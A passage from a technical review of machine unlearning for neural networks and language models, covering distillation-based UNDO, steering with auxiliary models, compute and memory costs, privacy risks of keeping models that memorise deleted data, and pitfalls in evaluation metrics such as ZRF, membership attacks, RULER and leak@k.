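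To reduce the compute, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three stages:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Make the student by mixing the teacher's weights with noise: θ_student = (1 − w) · θ_teacher + w · s · N.
3. Train the student to minimise KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) on unlabelled pretraining text, until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained task or has gone through the data once.

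N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, w sets how much of the teacher is replaced, and s scales the noise. With w = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and with w = s = 1 it is an untrained network. Most experiments used s = 0.1, so the damage comes mainly from shrinking the weights. For example, with w = 0.6 and s = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.20 + 0.018 = 0.218. Varying s made little difference at most values of w, and shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work.

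More damage makes the student more resistant to relearning, but repairing it takes longer. For Korean, resistance rose roughly linearly with w, and even w = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the gain was meaningful only once w reached about 0.55. At w = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of the retrained model with 60–80% of its compute. It also balanced retained performance and resistance to relearning better than UNDIAL and several methods designed to withstand relearning.

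The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, and UNDO slowed relearning for both biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU accuracy fell by about five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The students had trained on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Gemma had originally seen, which was too little to repair heavier damage:

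| Share of the weights removed (w) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The last figure is the score expected from guessing. If Gemma needed the same 35% of its pretraining data as the small language model, repair at w = 0.6 would take about 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as Lee and colleagues used. They expect developers with the original data and more compute to do better, which is plausible but untested at that scale. The case for this method is strongest when a company already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because unlearning the teacher first adds little to the total cost.

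A developer could also combine the designs, for example by using Divergence Decoding's three-model system as UNDO's teacher. That would bring the target closer to the retrained model's predictions, but all three models would have to process the distillation text.

Unlearning by direct fine-tuning has meanwhile become harder to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a technique that targets minor components of the model's internal representations. On WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and a third dataset, the technique lowered accuracy after relearning and left MMLU scores about the same. It narrows the gap with UNDO without a distillation run, so UNDO's advantage may be smaller today than it was over the 2025 baselines.

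## What the extra models cost

A developer who uses a second model may have to train it, hold it in memory during unlearning, run it whenever someone uses the system, and maintain it as further deletion requests arrive. Methods that steer the original model at every use tend to require less training, while those that end with a single model use almost all of their extra resources by the time unlearning finishes.

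| Method | Extra models to train | Extra models in memory during unlearning | Extra models at every use | Extra models to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | None | None | None |
| NPO, SCRUB | None | Frozen original | None | None |
| Incompetent teacher | None, if the teacher is random | Frozen original and the teacher | None | None |
| Knowledge gap alignment | Two, as large as the original | Both, plus the frozen original | None | None |
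| Harry Potter method | One, as large as the original | That model and the original, to make the labels | None | None |
| ULD | One, cut from the original | None besides the assistant | One | The assistant, which has memorised the forget set |
| Offset unlearning | One small model | The large model and a frozen small one, or their stored logits | Two | Both small models |
| Contrastive decoding, Divergence Decoding | Two small models | None besides the one in training | Two | Both, one of which has memorised the forget set |
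| Distilled Divergence Decoding | Two small models | Both, plus the frozen original | None | None |

### Training time

A random teacher needs no training. When Chundawat and colleagues removed a class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet18, unlearning with a random teacher was about 70 times as fast as retraining. With a teacher briefly trained on part of the retain set, it was about 20 times as fast. If retraining took 70 minutes, the two versions would take about 1 minute and 3.5 minutes, so training the teacher takes more than twice as long as the unlearning itself. Unlearning with the random teacher also took less than half as long as fine-tuning on random labels. An earlier method, UNSIR, was faster still, but it can only remove whole classes.

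Such ratios depend heavily on how many epochs each method runs. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) timed several methods for image classifiers on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 3090, and measured their memory at the same batch size:

| Method | Minutes | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.4 | 2,860 |
| SalUn | 6.1 | 4,993 |
| SCRUB | 9.4 | 3,715 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 12.4 | 2,949 |
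| Retraining | 70.1 | 2,949 |

At this scale, a second network adds modest overhead. SCRUB needs 30% more memory than gradient ascent, partly because it keeps a frozen teacher. But it finished sooner than plain fine-tuning and used less memory than SalUn, which restricts its updates to selected weights, and neither of those methods has a teacher.

For language models, ULD saves time by training under 20 million parameters in an assistant of about 1.3 billion. In Ji and colleagues' tests, an epoch of ULD took less than a third as long as an epoch of NPO on the same two A100 GPUs. Part of this gap may arise because the baselines saved memory by splitting the model's parameters across GPUs, which then had to keep exchanging them. ULD didn't need to do this, and the baselines could avoid it on GPUs with more memory.

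ULD also trains on three times as many forget-set examples, because GPT-3.5 adds paraphrases. If the timing refers to an epoch of the original data, the added examples would cancel most of the time saved. Adapters on the full-size model made the baselines faster too, but they forgot less well and were still slower than ULD.

### Memory and hardware

Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing it. With the widely used Adam optimiser and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes for the weight, a more precise copy of it, its gradient and two running averages, while a frozen parameter needs 2 bytes. By this estimate, fully training Llama 2 7B takes about 107 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 holds, while ULD's assistant and its adapters take about 3 GB. Both figures leave out the memory used to process the text.

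The same arithmetic may explain the hardware that *UCD* lists for Llama 2 70B, which it steers with two 13-billion-parameter models:

| Method | Hardware for unlearning | Hardware for use |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 8 H200s | 1 H200 |
| Gradient difference | More than 8 H200s | 1 H200 |
| NPO | More than 8 H200s | 1 H200 |
| Contrastive decoding | 2 L40s | 4 H200s |

Fully training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1,120 GB of memory, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB (141 GB each). Gradient ascent would therefore barely fit, but NPO would not, because it also needs a frozen copy of the model, which takes another 140 GB. *UCD* describes earlier methods as infeasible at this size, although its table lists gradient ascent as running on eight H200s.

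For a 13-billion-parameter original, contrastive decoding again needed two L40s for training, while the baselines needed at least two A100s. These comparisons may not be entirely even. Full training of a 13-billion-parameter auxiliary would take about 208 GB, over twice what two L40s hold, so the auxiliaries were probably trained with a method that uses less memory, such as adapters. Adapters would also have reduced the baselines' memory use.

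Contrastive decoding saves on training but needs four times as much hardware for as long as the 70-billion-parameter model stays in service. A careful set-up could probably reduce that, since the three models' weights come to 192 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and would fit on two H200s.

Offset unlearning needed four A100s in Ji and colleagues' study, while every other method needed two. But they steered a 7-billion-parameter model with two others of the same size, so the system consisted of three full-size models. Huang and colleagues steered a larger model, Llama 2 13B, with two 7-billion-parameter models and trained only adapters, which took a single A100.

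Storing the two frozen models' logits in advance saves compute but takes disk space. Since α is fixed during training, the developer can combine the two models' logits and store one set. At 2 bytes per logit and 32,000 possible tokens, that set takes 64 KB for each position in the text, or about 51 GB for the 0.8 million tokens of MUSE News.

### Compute at every use

To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. Two auxiliary models with n parameters each add 2n apiece. The total rises from 2N to

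2N + 2n + 2n = 2(N + 2n)

which is an increase of 2n/N. With a single auxiliary model, as in ULD, the increase is n/N.

| Original model | Auxiliary models | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Two of 7 billion | 20% |
| 70 billion | Two of 13 billion | 37% |
| 13 billion | Two of 7 billion | 108% |
| 8 billion | Two of 1 billion | 25% |
| 6.7 billion (ULD) | One of 1.3 billion | 19% |

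*UCD*'s main experiments used a combination in which the pair of extra models requires 108% as much compute as the original model. Steering is much more attractive when the original is many times larger than the pair. The trigram tables from the Divergence Decoding experiments add practically no compute.

Merchant and Levy checked the formula on servers with eight H100 or B200 GPUs. They timed more than 1,200 combinations of models, with vocabularies from about 33,000 to 262,000 tokens, and added up the GPU-hours that all three models used. The measured increases were close to 2n/N. They tested only combinations in which the two small models together were no larger than the original, so the tests don't cover *UCD*'s 13-billion-parameter set-up, where the pair is larger than the original.

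The small models need extra compute, but they add little delay if they run on their own GPUs at the same time as the large one. They finish first, so the system only has to bring the three sets of logits together. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, it moves about a quarter of a megabyte per small model for each token. Merchant and Levy found that generation took less than 0.1% longer in most configurations, and 0.2–0.5% longer for original models below 20 billion parameters with the largest vocabulary.

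The extra GPUs still cost money, although one pair of small models can serve several copies of the large model. Running all three models in turn on one machine would increase the wait by roughly the percentages in the table above.

### When distilling is cheaper than steering

A developer can avoid this continuing extra compute by distilling the three-model system into one model. Whether that saves compute overall depends on how much text the model will process afterwards.

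Each time a training token passes through the distillation run, the student needs about 6N operations, 2N to make its prediction and 4N to compute the gradients. The teacher needs another 2N for the frozen original and 4n for the small pair, for a total of 8N + 4n. Afterwards, every token served saves the 4n operations that the pair would have used. With D for the number of training tokens multiplied by the number of epochs, distilling pays off once

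served tokens > D · (8N + 4n) / 4n = D · (2N/n + 1)

With an 8-billion-parameter original, a pair of 1-billion-parameter models and 10 million training-token passes, distillation takes 68 billion operations per pass and saves 4 billion per served token. It therefore reduces total computation only after 170 million served tokens, or 170,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, counting both the prompt and the answer. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but a bank that wants to run one historical test might never reach it.

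Merchant and Levy's own formula gives 130 million because it uses 6N + 4n, which leaves out the frozen original model. Their teacher uses that model's logits, so 170 million is the better estimate if the teacher runs in every epoch. A developer could instead run the teacher once and reuse its logits. If the 10 million passes were ten epochs over one million tokens, this would lower the break-even point to 125 million, but storing the logits would take about 260 GB with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

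The threshold is lower for smaller jobs. Five epochs on MUSE News come to 4 million passes, and with a 7-billion-parameter original and a 1.3-billion-parameter pair, distillation takes less total compute than steering after about 47 million tokens. Merchant and Levy tried eight learning rates for the fine-tuned and distilled models. Tuning with eight full runs in the first example would raise the threshold to about 1.4 billion tokens, whereas a developer who steers can change α without training anything.

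### Steering compared with gradient ascent

The cost of training the small pair drops out of that calculation because both options need it. It matters when the alternative is direct fine-tuning. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, an earlier workshop paper, worked out when steering becomes more expensive than plain gradient ascent on the large model:

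served tokens > (3N / 2n) · E · F − (3/2) · e · (R + F)

F and R are the numbers of tokens in the forget and retain sets, E is the number of epochs for the large model, and e is the number for the small models. The formula assumes that both methods work equally well.

With the same 8-billion and 1-billion-parameter models, one million tokens in each set and ten epochs throughout, steering takes less total compute for the first 90 million tokens of use. But direct fine-tuning often needs fewer epochs. The best gradient-ascent run in Merchant and Levy's later TOFU comparison took three, which would reduce the figure to 6 million. If the retain set were nine times as large as the forget set, as in TOFU's 10% task, training the small models would take more compute than the whole gradient-ascent run, even if that run took ten epochs.

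These figures exclude pretraining a clean small model when none exists. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, a modest amount today, takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, nearly 180 times as many as the distillation run above. Spread over many requests, this adds little compute to each one, but for a single small deletion it would take far more than any other step.

### Repeated requests

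Forgetting with a random teacher takes no more computation for the tenth request than for the first. Chundawat and colleagues had a model forget rockets, mushrooms and lamps one after another, and its accuracy on both retained and forgotten pictures stayed close to that of a retrained model. Each request needed only another short round of training.

With steering, the developer has to choose how to combine requests. One option is to train a separate forget-trained model for each request and share one clean model among them. Ten requests would then require running eleven small models at every use. With 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and an 8-billion-parameter original, the extra compute would rise from 25% for one request to 138% for ten.

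The other option is to keep a single forget-trained model and update it with each request, so the compute stays constant. But retraining it from scratch on all the requests so far requires the developer to keep every text that someone asked them to delete. Training it only on the newest text avoids this, but the small model may gradually lose the earlier material. The system would then stop suppressing that material, and the original model could reveal it again.

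Storage is a smaller burden. A 1-billion-parameter model takes up about 2 GB, and an 8-billion-parameter one about 16 GB. ULD's adapters need only about 40 MB because the rest of the assistant is made of the original model's layers. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a pool of small models that developers can combine with the same large one for different purposes. A company might load one offset for users in one country and none elsewhere. This suits requests that apply to different users, but offsets for requests that apply to everyone still accumulate.

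The forgetting strength, α, may also need to change with each new pair or new version of the original. Trying another value takes one round of testing, which is far less work than another fine-tuning run on a large model, but the developer still needs some way to recognise the right value.

The small models also have to answer in the same format as the large one. In their workshop paper, Merchant and Levy describe a large model that writes a numbered list of shares to buy. If a small model predicts a ticker symbol after "1." where the large one predicts a company name, the offset at that point reflects formatting instead of knowledge. When one small model matches the large model's format and the other doesn't, the differences don't cancel and the output can become unstable.

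This problem arose when steering the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with its 4-billion-parameter version. Training the small models on questions and answers written by the large one reduced it. A developer who later changes how the large model formats its answers may have to repeat that work.

ULD also needs new paraphrases and wrong answers for each request. On TOFU's 10% task, this means 2,400 pieces of text for 400 examples, counting questions and answers separately. The text costs little, but someone has to check that the paraphrases preserve the facts.

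### Storing what someone asked to delete

Several of these methods handle a deletion request by training another model to memorize the data being deleted. ULD's assistant is trained on several wordings of the forget set, and one model in a contrastive pair is trained on the forget set too. The developer has to keep these models for as long as it uses them for steering. Dong and colleagues raise this objection in proposing UNDIAL, which keeps no such model.

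The auxiliary model is a greater risk than its size suggests. The original model still contains the sensitive data, but mixed with everything else it has learned, so an attacker has to know what to ask. The auxiliary model is a compact copy of just the sensitive part. An attacker who obtained both models in a pair could search for the prompts where their outputs differ most to find out what the developer had tried to hide.

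Huang and colleagues argue that offset unlearning avoids the problem, because it trains its small model to avoid the forgotten answers and lets the developer delete the sensitive text afterwards. They contrast this with methods that keep a growing list of deleted items to insert into prompts. Their objection also applies to ULD and contrastive decoding, which keep a model instead of a list. But their own offset may also reveal a forgotten answer, for example if it lowers the score for "geology" far more than for any other word after "Hina Ameen mainly writes about". Huang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could exploit this.

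A developer with a legal duty to erase personal data faces a further difficulty, since it would hold the data in two models instead of one. *UCD* warns against presenting its method as permanent deletion.

Small models have the advantage of being easy to swap and discard. If a court reverses a takedown order, the developer can switch off the offset and recover the original model exactly. After direct fine-tuning, the developer would need a saved copy of the full model to do this. If the developer later trains a successor without the disputed data, it can discard the auxiliary models.

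Before distillation, deleting the memorising model undoes the forgetting, because the original model is unchanged. Distillation removes this dependence, so it may be worthwhile even at query volumes where steering would take less compute.

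## How a second model complicates evaluation

A second model can increase the resources that unlearning requires and can also distort its evaluation. Some studies use the same network to set the training target and to test the result. In others, the second model is part of the system being tested, so the result applies only while that model is running.

### The zero retrain forgetting score

Chundawat and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't need a retrained model. Their *zero retrain forgetting* (ZRF) score compares the unlearned model with a random network on the forget set:

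ZRF = 1 − average over the forget set of JS(M(x), T(x))

Here M(x) is the unlearned model's output for example x, and T(x) is the random network's. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. The score is 1 when the outputs are identical and falls as the unlearned model's answers become more definite.

T is also the incompetent teacher used in the training loss. The forget term of that loss reaches zero only when the student's output equals the teacher's, which also makes ZRF exactly 1. A high score therefore shows that training brought the student close to its target, but doesn't show whether the target was right. Testing with a different random network would change little, because random networks all produce roughly uniform outputs.

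The table gives the ZRF scores for several of the image experiments, along with the probability that a membership attack labels a forgotten picture as training data.

| Forgotten class and network | ZRF: original | ZRF: retrained | ZRF: unlearned | Attack: original | Attack: retrained | Attack: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
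| Mushrooms, ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Babies, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Babies, vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

A higher ZRF does not necessarily mean better unlearning, because unlearning is supposed to imitate retraining, and a retrained model can score lower than an unlearned one. The unlearned model scores 0.98 or 0.99 for every class. The retrained model's score varies because the retained images contain more information about some forgotten classes than about others. For the baby class on ResNet18, the retrained model scores 0.87, much closer to the original model's 0.84 than to the unlearned model's 0.98.

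These differences may be larger than they look. Using the formula with base-2 logarithms, a model that was certain of its answer among 20 classes would score about 0.15 against a uniform teacher. The original model scored 0.87 on rockets even though it classified most of them correctly, which suggests that the published scores use some additional scaling.

Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal score lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the model, the dataset and the forget set. They write that the best target is the score a retrained model would get, yet they also present the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 on rockets as a sign of effective forgetting. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (2024) treats values close to 1 as effective forgetting without mentioning that the ideal score varies. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024),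 a survey, notes only that the score is controversial for some designs of unlearning algorithm.

ZRF is more useful when compared with the retrained model's score. In the experiment on recognising activities from smartphone sensors, the retrained model scored 0.72 on the forgotten person's data. After one epoch of unlearning, the student scored 0.67 with 30% of the retain set and 0.79 with all of it, so by this measure it forgot slightly too little in the first case and too much in the second. But this comparison requires a retrained model, which ZRF was meant to make unnecessary.

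Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the score on a test set instead, since the model has learned nothing specific about those examples. This makes sense when the forget set is a random sample, but it works less well when the forget set is a whole class, such as rockets, because the original model also recognises new pictures of that class.

### A reference from unseen data

In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) propose a score that needs neither a random network nor a retrained one. For each class, they average the unlearned model's predictions on forgotten examples and the original model's predictions on unseen examples, then measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two averages. The ideal value is always zero. In their experiments, the score correlated at 0.92 with the unlearned model's divergence from a retrained one.

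This is a better reference than random output, but it can also be circular. LoTUS, itself an unlearning method, flattens a teacher's predictions until the student's accuracy on the forget set matches the original model's accuracy on unseen data. A method trained towards behaviour on unseen data has an advantage on a test that uses the same reference. Knowledge gap alignment and reference-guided unlearning would share that advantage. Large errors on individual pictures can also cancel out in the averages.

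Spartalis and colleagues also calculated the average gap between unlearned and retrained models, using the same four measures as Mirlach and colleagues. They removed a random part of the training data, usually 10%, in eight combinations of dataset and network, with three random seeds each. Of the nine methods tested, the incompetent teacher had the largest gap in five of the eight combinations. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, its gap was 26.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for LoTUS. It had the smallest gap in one combination, ResNet18 on photographs of faces. The comparison somewhat favours LoTUS, because Spartalis and colleagues tuned it but ran the other methods with their published settings. Even so, a method that scores almost perfectly on ZRF can produce a model that is far from a retrained one.

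### When a failed attack is a bad sign

A membership attack labels the rocket pictures as training data with a probability of 0.98 for the original model and 0.002 after unlearning. Chundawat and colleagues count the low figure as protection, but a model retrained without those pictures scores 0.52. The attack relies on how confident a model's predictions are, and a network that has learned about other vehicles is fairly confident about some rockets, so an unlearned model that is uncertain about all of them has forgotten too much.

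An attacker could learn from the near-zero figure that someone removed rockets as a class, even if it doesn't help them tell the forgotten rocket pictures from other rocket pictures. The model may be equally uncertain about both. Elsewhere in their paper, Chundawat and colleagues similarly warn that consistently wrong answers about one group of examples would show a deliberate effort to forget it. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* cites them when recommending the retrained model's attack probability as the target.

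A result close to the retrained model's can still be misleading if the attack is weak. According to *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), commonly used attacks overestimate the privacy that unlearning provides, and attacks that adapt to each example are significantly stronger. A probability of 0.6 for the correct class might be normal for a blurred picture that the model never saw but suspiciously low for a clear one, and a single threshold treats the two alike. Methods that give every forgotten picture the same target should be especially vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because the easy pictures would stand out.

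Average accuracy can hide differences too. Suppose the retrained and unlearned models each classify 70 of 100 forgotten pictures correctly. They could still disagree on up to 60 of them if they misclassify different pictures. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the models example by example. It also finds that evaluations on randomly chosen examples understate the privacy leakage.

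### Traces inside the network

A model can pass all these output tests and still represent the forgotten data differently from a retrained model. *RULER*, from May 2026, measures this with the activations just before the output layer. It treats each record's activations as a vector and compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It defines four measures:

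- *M1* is the average similarity between a forgotten record's vector in the unlearned model and its vector in the retrained model.
- *M2* is M1 minus the median similarity for retained records. It should be zero, and a negative value means that the forgotten records match the retrained model less well than the retained ones do.
- *M3* is the change in a forgotten record's similarity to the retrained model as a result of unlearning.
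- *M4* needs no retrained model. It finds the retained record most similar to each forgotten one and ranks that similarity among the same figures for retained records. The expected rank is 0.5. A higher one suggests remaining memorisation, and a lower one suggests that unlearning pushed the record too far away.

The main experiment used ten tabular datasets and a network with two hidden layers. It removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records and repeated each case with ten random seeds. The original and retrained models started from the same random weights, because networks that start from different weights can have vectors that don't align even when the networks behave identically.

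Gradient ascent, gradient difference, fine-tuning on retained data alone, and SCRUB all passed the output tests on average. Accuracy held up, and the membership attack stayed within five percentage points of chance. But M2 was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10.

The incompetent teacher also passed the output tests at all three sizes, while M2 was −0.0031, −0.0037 and −0.0048. M2 was negative on all ten datasets at each size, which gives a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible for this test with ten datasets. M4 was not significantly different from 0.5.

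This is evidence of a consistent trace, but the trace is tiny and the result is sensitive to how M2 is calculated. M2 subtracts a median from a mean, and a few badly aligned records can pull a mean down. When *RULER* used the mean for both groups, only 3 of the 12 results for the other methods stayed significant and 5 changed sign. But pairs of independently retrained models gave M2 values centred near zero, so the use of a median doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

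Training on small batches instead of the full dataset also reversed the sign for three of the four main methods. *RULER* does not show how an attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs could exploit the trace. Unlike the original, the paper's single-teacher version of the method pulls retained records towards the random network and uses the true labels to counteract that pull.

M4 gives a much larger signal when a model has memorised individuals. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, the images of people in the smallest forget set had an average rank of 0.94 before unlearning. SCRUB reduced it to 0.24, well below the expected 0.5. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning on retained data left ranks between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three forget-set sizes.

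Dehghani and colleagues found larger traces by trying to restore a removed class, and the size of the effect depended on the attack. Besides retraining the final layer on random vectors, they tested an earlier attack that rebuilds the class's output weights from five real pictures. Average accuracy on the removed class was:

| Dataset and model | After unlearning | Random vectors | Five real pictures |
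|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 0% | 33% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, SCRUB | 0% | 33% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, incompetent teacher | 1% | 96% | 71% |
| Tiny ImageNet, retrained | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SCRUB | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Tiny ImageNet, incompetent teacher | 3% | 44% | 86% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the incompetent teacher looks only slightly worse than retraining when tested with random vectors, but the gap is 82 points with five real pictures. SCRUB matches or beats retraining in three of the four comparisons but fails clearly in the other. The evidence that some knowledge of the class survived is the amount by which recovery exceeds that of a retrained model, because even a model that never saw the class can learn to recognise it from general features.

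### Which system passed the test?

With logit subtraction or a logit offset, a benchmark tests the original model, the auxiliary models, the forgetting strength and any filter together. Merchant and Levy's linear rule has a combined score of 0.78 on TOFU's 10% task. Setting α to zero leaves the original model, which scores 0.02. Both scores come from the same 8-billion-parameter weights, so the higher one does not measure what those weights contain.

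Tests of the large model's internals can't detect forgetting by steering, because the model's activations on a given text are the same with and without the offset. A relearning attack is unnecessary, since anyone able to train the large model can run it without the auxiliary models. Comparing steering with fine-tuning on output tests alone therefore leaves out the tests that steering is bound to fail. Output tests, internal tests and relearning attacks can all be applied to a distilled model.

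The result also stops applying when a developer changes any component, for example by updating the original model. Changing α matters too, even though the combined score may barely change. Raising α from 1.4 to 3 lowered the privacy score from 0.96 to 0.64, but the forgetting score rose, so the combined score fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

### Privacy scores after banning tokens

The rank-based version of Divergence Decoding bans k tokens at every position. If the actual next token in a text is one of them, that token has zero probability and infinite prediction loss.

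Membership attacks rank texts by the model's loss on them. A single banned word, which the model gives zero probability, can make a text's loss infinite however well the model predicts the rest, even if the model never saw the text. Many texts then tie at infinity, so their scores don't distinguish mild forgetting from extreme forgetting.

This is why Merchant and Levy use the kth-highest logit instead of a ban in privacy tests. Suppose k is 20, the real next word has a probability of 0.80 and the twentieth most likely token has a probability of 0.001. If the real word is given the twentieth token's logit and no other logit changes, its probability falls to about 0.005 after rescaling and its loss is 5.3, which is high but finite.

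This makes the score meaningful, but it applies to a different system from one that bans the tokens. When k = 1, giving the most divergent token the highest logit changes nothing if that token is already the most likely one. The privacy score was 0.38, the same as for the original model, yet the forgetting score rose from 0.01 to 0.64. This suggests that Merchant and Levy measured forgetting with the ban and privacy without it. A developer relying on the privacy score would have to deploy the version that produced it.

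### Sampling many answers

Most benchmarks check one answer per question, usually the one a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Real systems often sample from the probabilities instead, so a user who asks repeatedly may get an answer that the benchmark missed. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk with

leak@k = expected value of the highest leakage score among k sampled answers

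The leakage score for one answer lies between 0 and 1. On TOFU, it is 1 if a separate language model judges that the answer implies the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers to each question and calculate the result for values of k up to 128. If c of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is the probability that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

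1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two leaking answers, the estimate is 0.01 for k = 1 but 0.87 for k = 128.

Their TOFU results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 include a retrained model:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
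| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking answers to the forget set.

They conclude that nearly all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the retrained model also scores 0.622 with 128 samples, although it was never trained on the forgotten authors. Some facts are easy to guess in that many attempts, and the automatic judge may accept some wrong answers. In an example from MUSE News, the question is which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

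An unlearned model should leak about as much as the retrained model, not zero. Gradient difference and NPO leak more than retraining does, BLUR-NPO leaks somewhat less, and RULE leaks so much less that it over-forgets by the usual standard. Over-forgetting may be acceptable for dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't imitate a model that never saw the data.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU barely grew with more samples when they set this share to 20%, but rose steeply when they allowed all tokens, even at a low temperature.

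Merchant and Levy used leak@k on TOFU to show that their distilled model leaks no more than a retrained one. They describe the linear and rank-based versions of Divergence Decoding, which steer the model's outputs, as competitive. This is good evidence that the low scores don't depend on checking only one answer. They call the test adversarial prompting, but leak@k, as Reisizadeh and colleagues define it, repeats the same question, so it doesn't cover prompts designed to get around the unlearning. The results for the two steered versions again hold only while the auxiliary models are running. All three versions also benefit from TOFU's ready-made clean model.

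### A short protocol

A fair evaluation of a method with a second model needs at least five steps:

1. **Compare with a retrained model.** Report the distance from its scores, example by example where possible, instead of applying a fixed threshold. On one of *RULER*'s datasets, with ten forgotten records, the membership attack was 70% accurate even on the retrained model, so that model would have failed a test that required a result near 50%.
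2. **Use several seeds.** Vary the starting weights, the choice of forget set and any random teacher. In *RULER*, the standard deviation of M4 across forget sets reached 0.11 with about a dozen records but was at most 0.015 with 1,000 or more. Differences between several retrained models also show how much variation is normal.
3. **Tune α on separate data.** Merchant and Levy tried 16 values with their smaller pair and reported the best one on the same benchmark. A stricter test would choose α on half of the forgotten authors and report results on the other half. A developer without a retrained model could rehearse on a small practice deletion where retraining is cheap, although the best α may not carry over.
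4. **Test with and without the auxiliary model.** For a steered system, the second result shows what someone with only the original weights would get. For a distilled model, which should work alone, remove the auxiliary models before every test.
5. **Test after further training.** Give the unlearned and retrained models the same additional training and compare how quickly the forgotten material returns, using more than one attack. Lee and colleagues' students that started from the original weights matched an ideal teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still relearned quickly, so good results on the first four steps can't replace this one.

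## Comparisons with direct fine-tuning

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so comparisons by other people deserve more weight. Two large ones cover language models. Lee and colleagues tested part of the Harry Potter method and a relative of it, task vectors, beside gradient ascent and NPO when they introduced MUSE. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, ran eight methods in one codebase, including UNDIAL. Merchant and Levy, Ji and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues reran other people's methods as baselines for their own, which gives them an interest in the result. Each study held different things equal:

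| Study | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, at most ten epochs | Only gradient ascent and NPO could train on retained text |
| Dorna and colleagues | Number of tuning trials, roughly | How well the range of learning rates suited each method |
| Merchant and Levy | The same search over learning rates and epochs for fine-tuned methods | Only Divergence Decoding had a clean small model |
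| Ji and colleagues | Batch size, epochs, rule for choosing the epoch | ULD had extra training text and a learning rate 100 times as high |
| Zhong and colleagues | Every baseline tried on two data formats, with the better result reported | DUET trained on questions without answers |

### Subtracting weights instead of logits

A *task vector* is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters, an idea that Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. To unlearn with one, the developer trains a copy of the original model on the forget set, as in the Harry Potter method, and subtracts the change in weights:

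θ_unlearned = θ_original − α · (θ_reinforced − θ_original)

If the extra training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that change with α = 1 lowers the original weight to 0.47. The result is a single model, and the developer can delete the reinforced copy.

For small changes, subtracting weights does nearly the same thing as subtracting logits. With d for the task vector and l for the logits, and assuming that the logits change in proportion to the weights,

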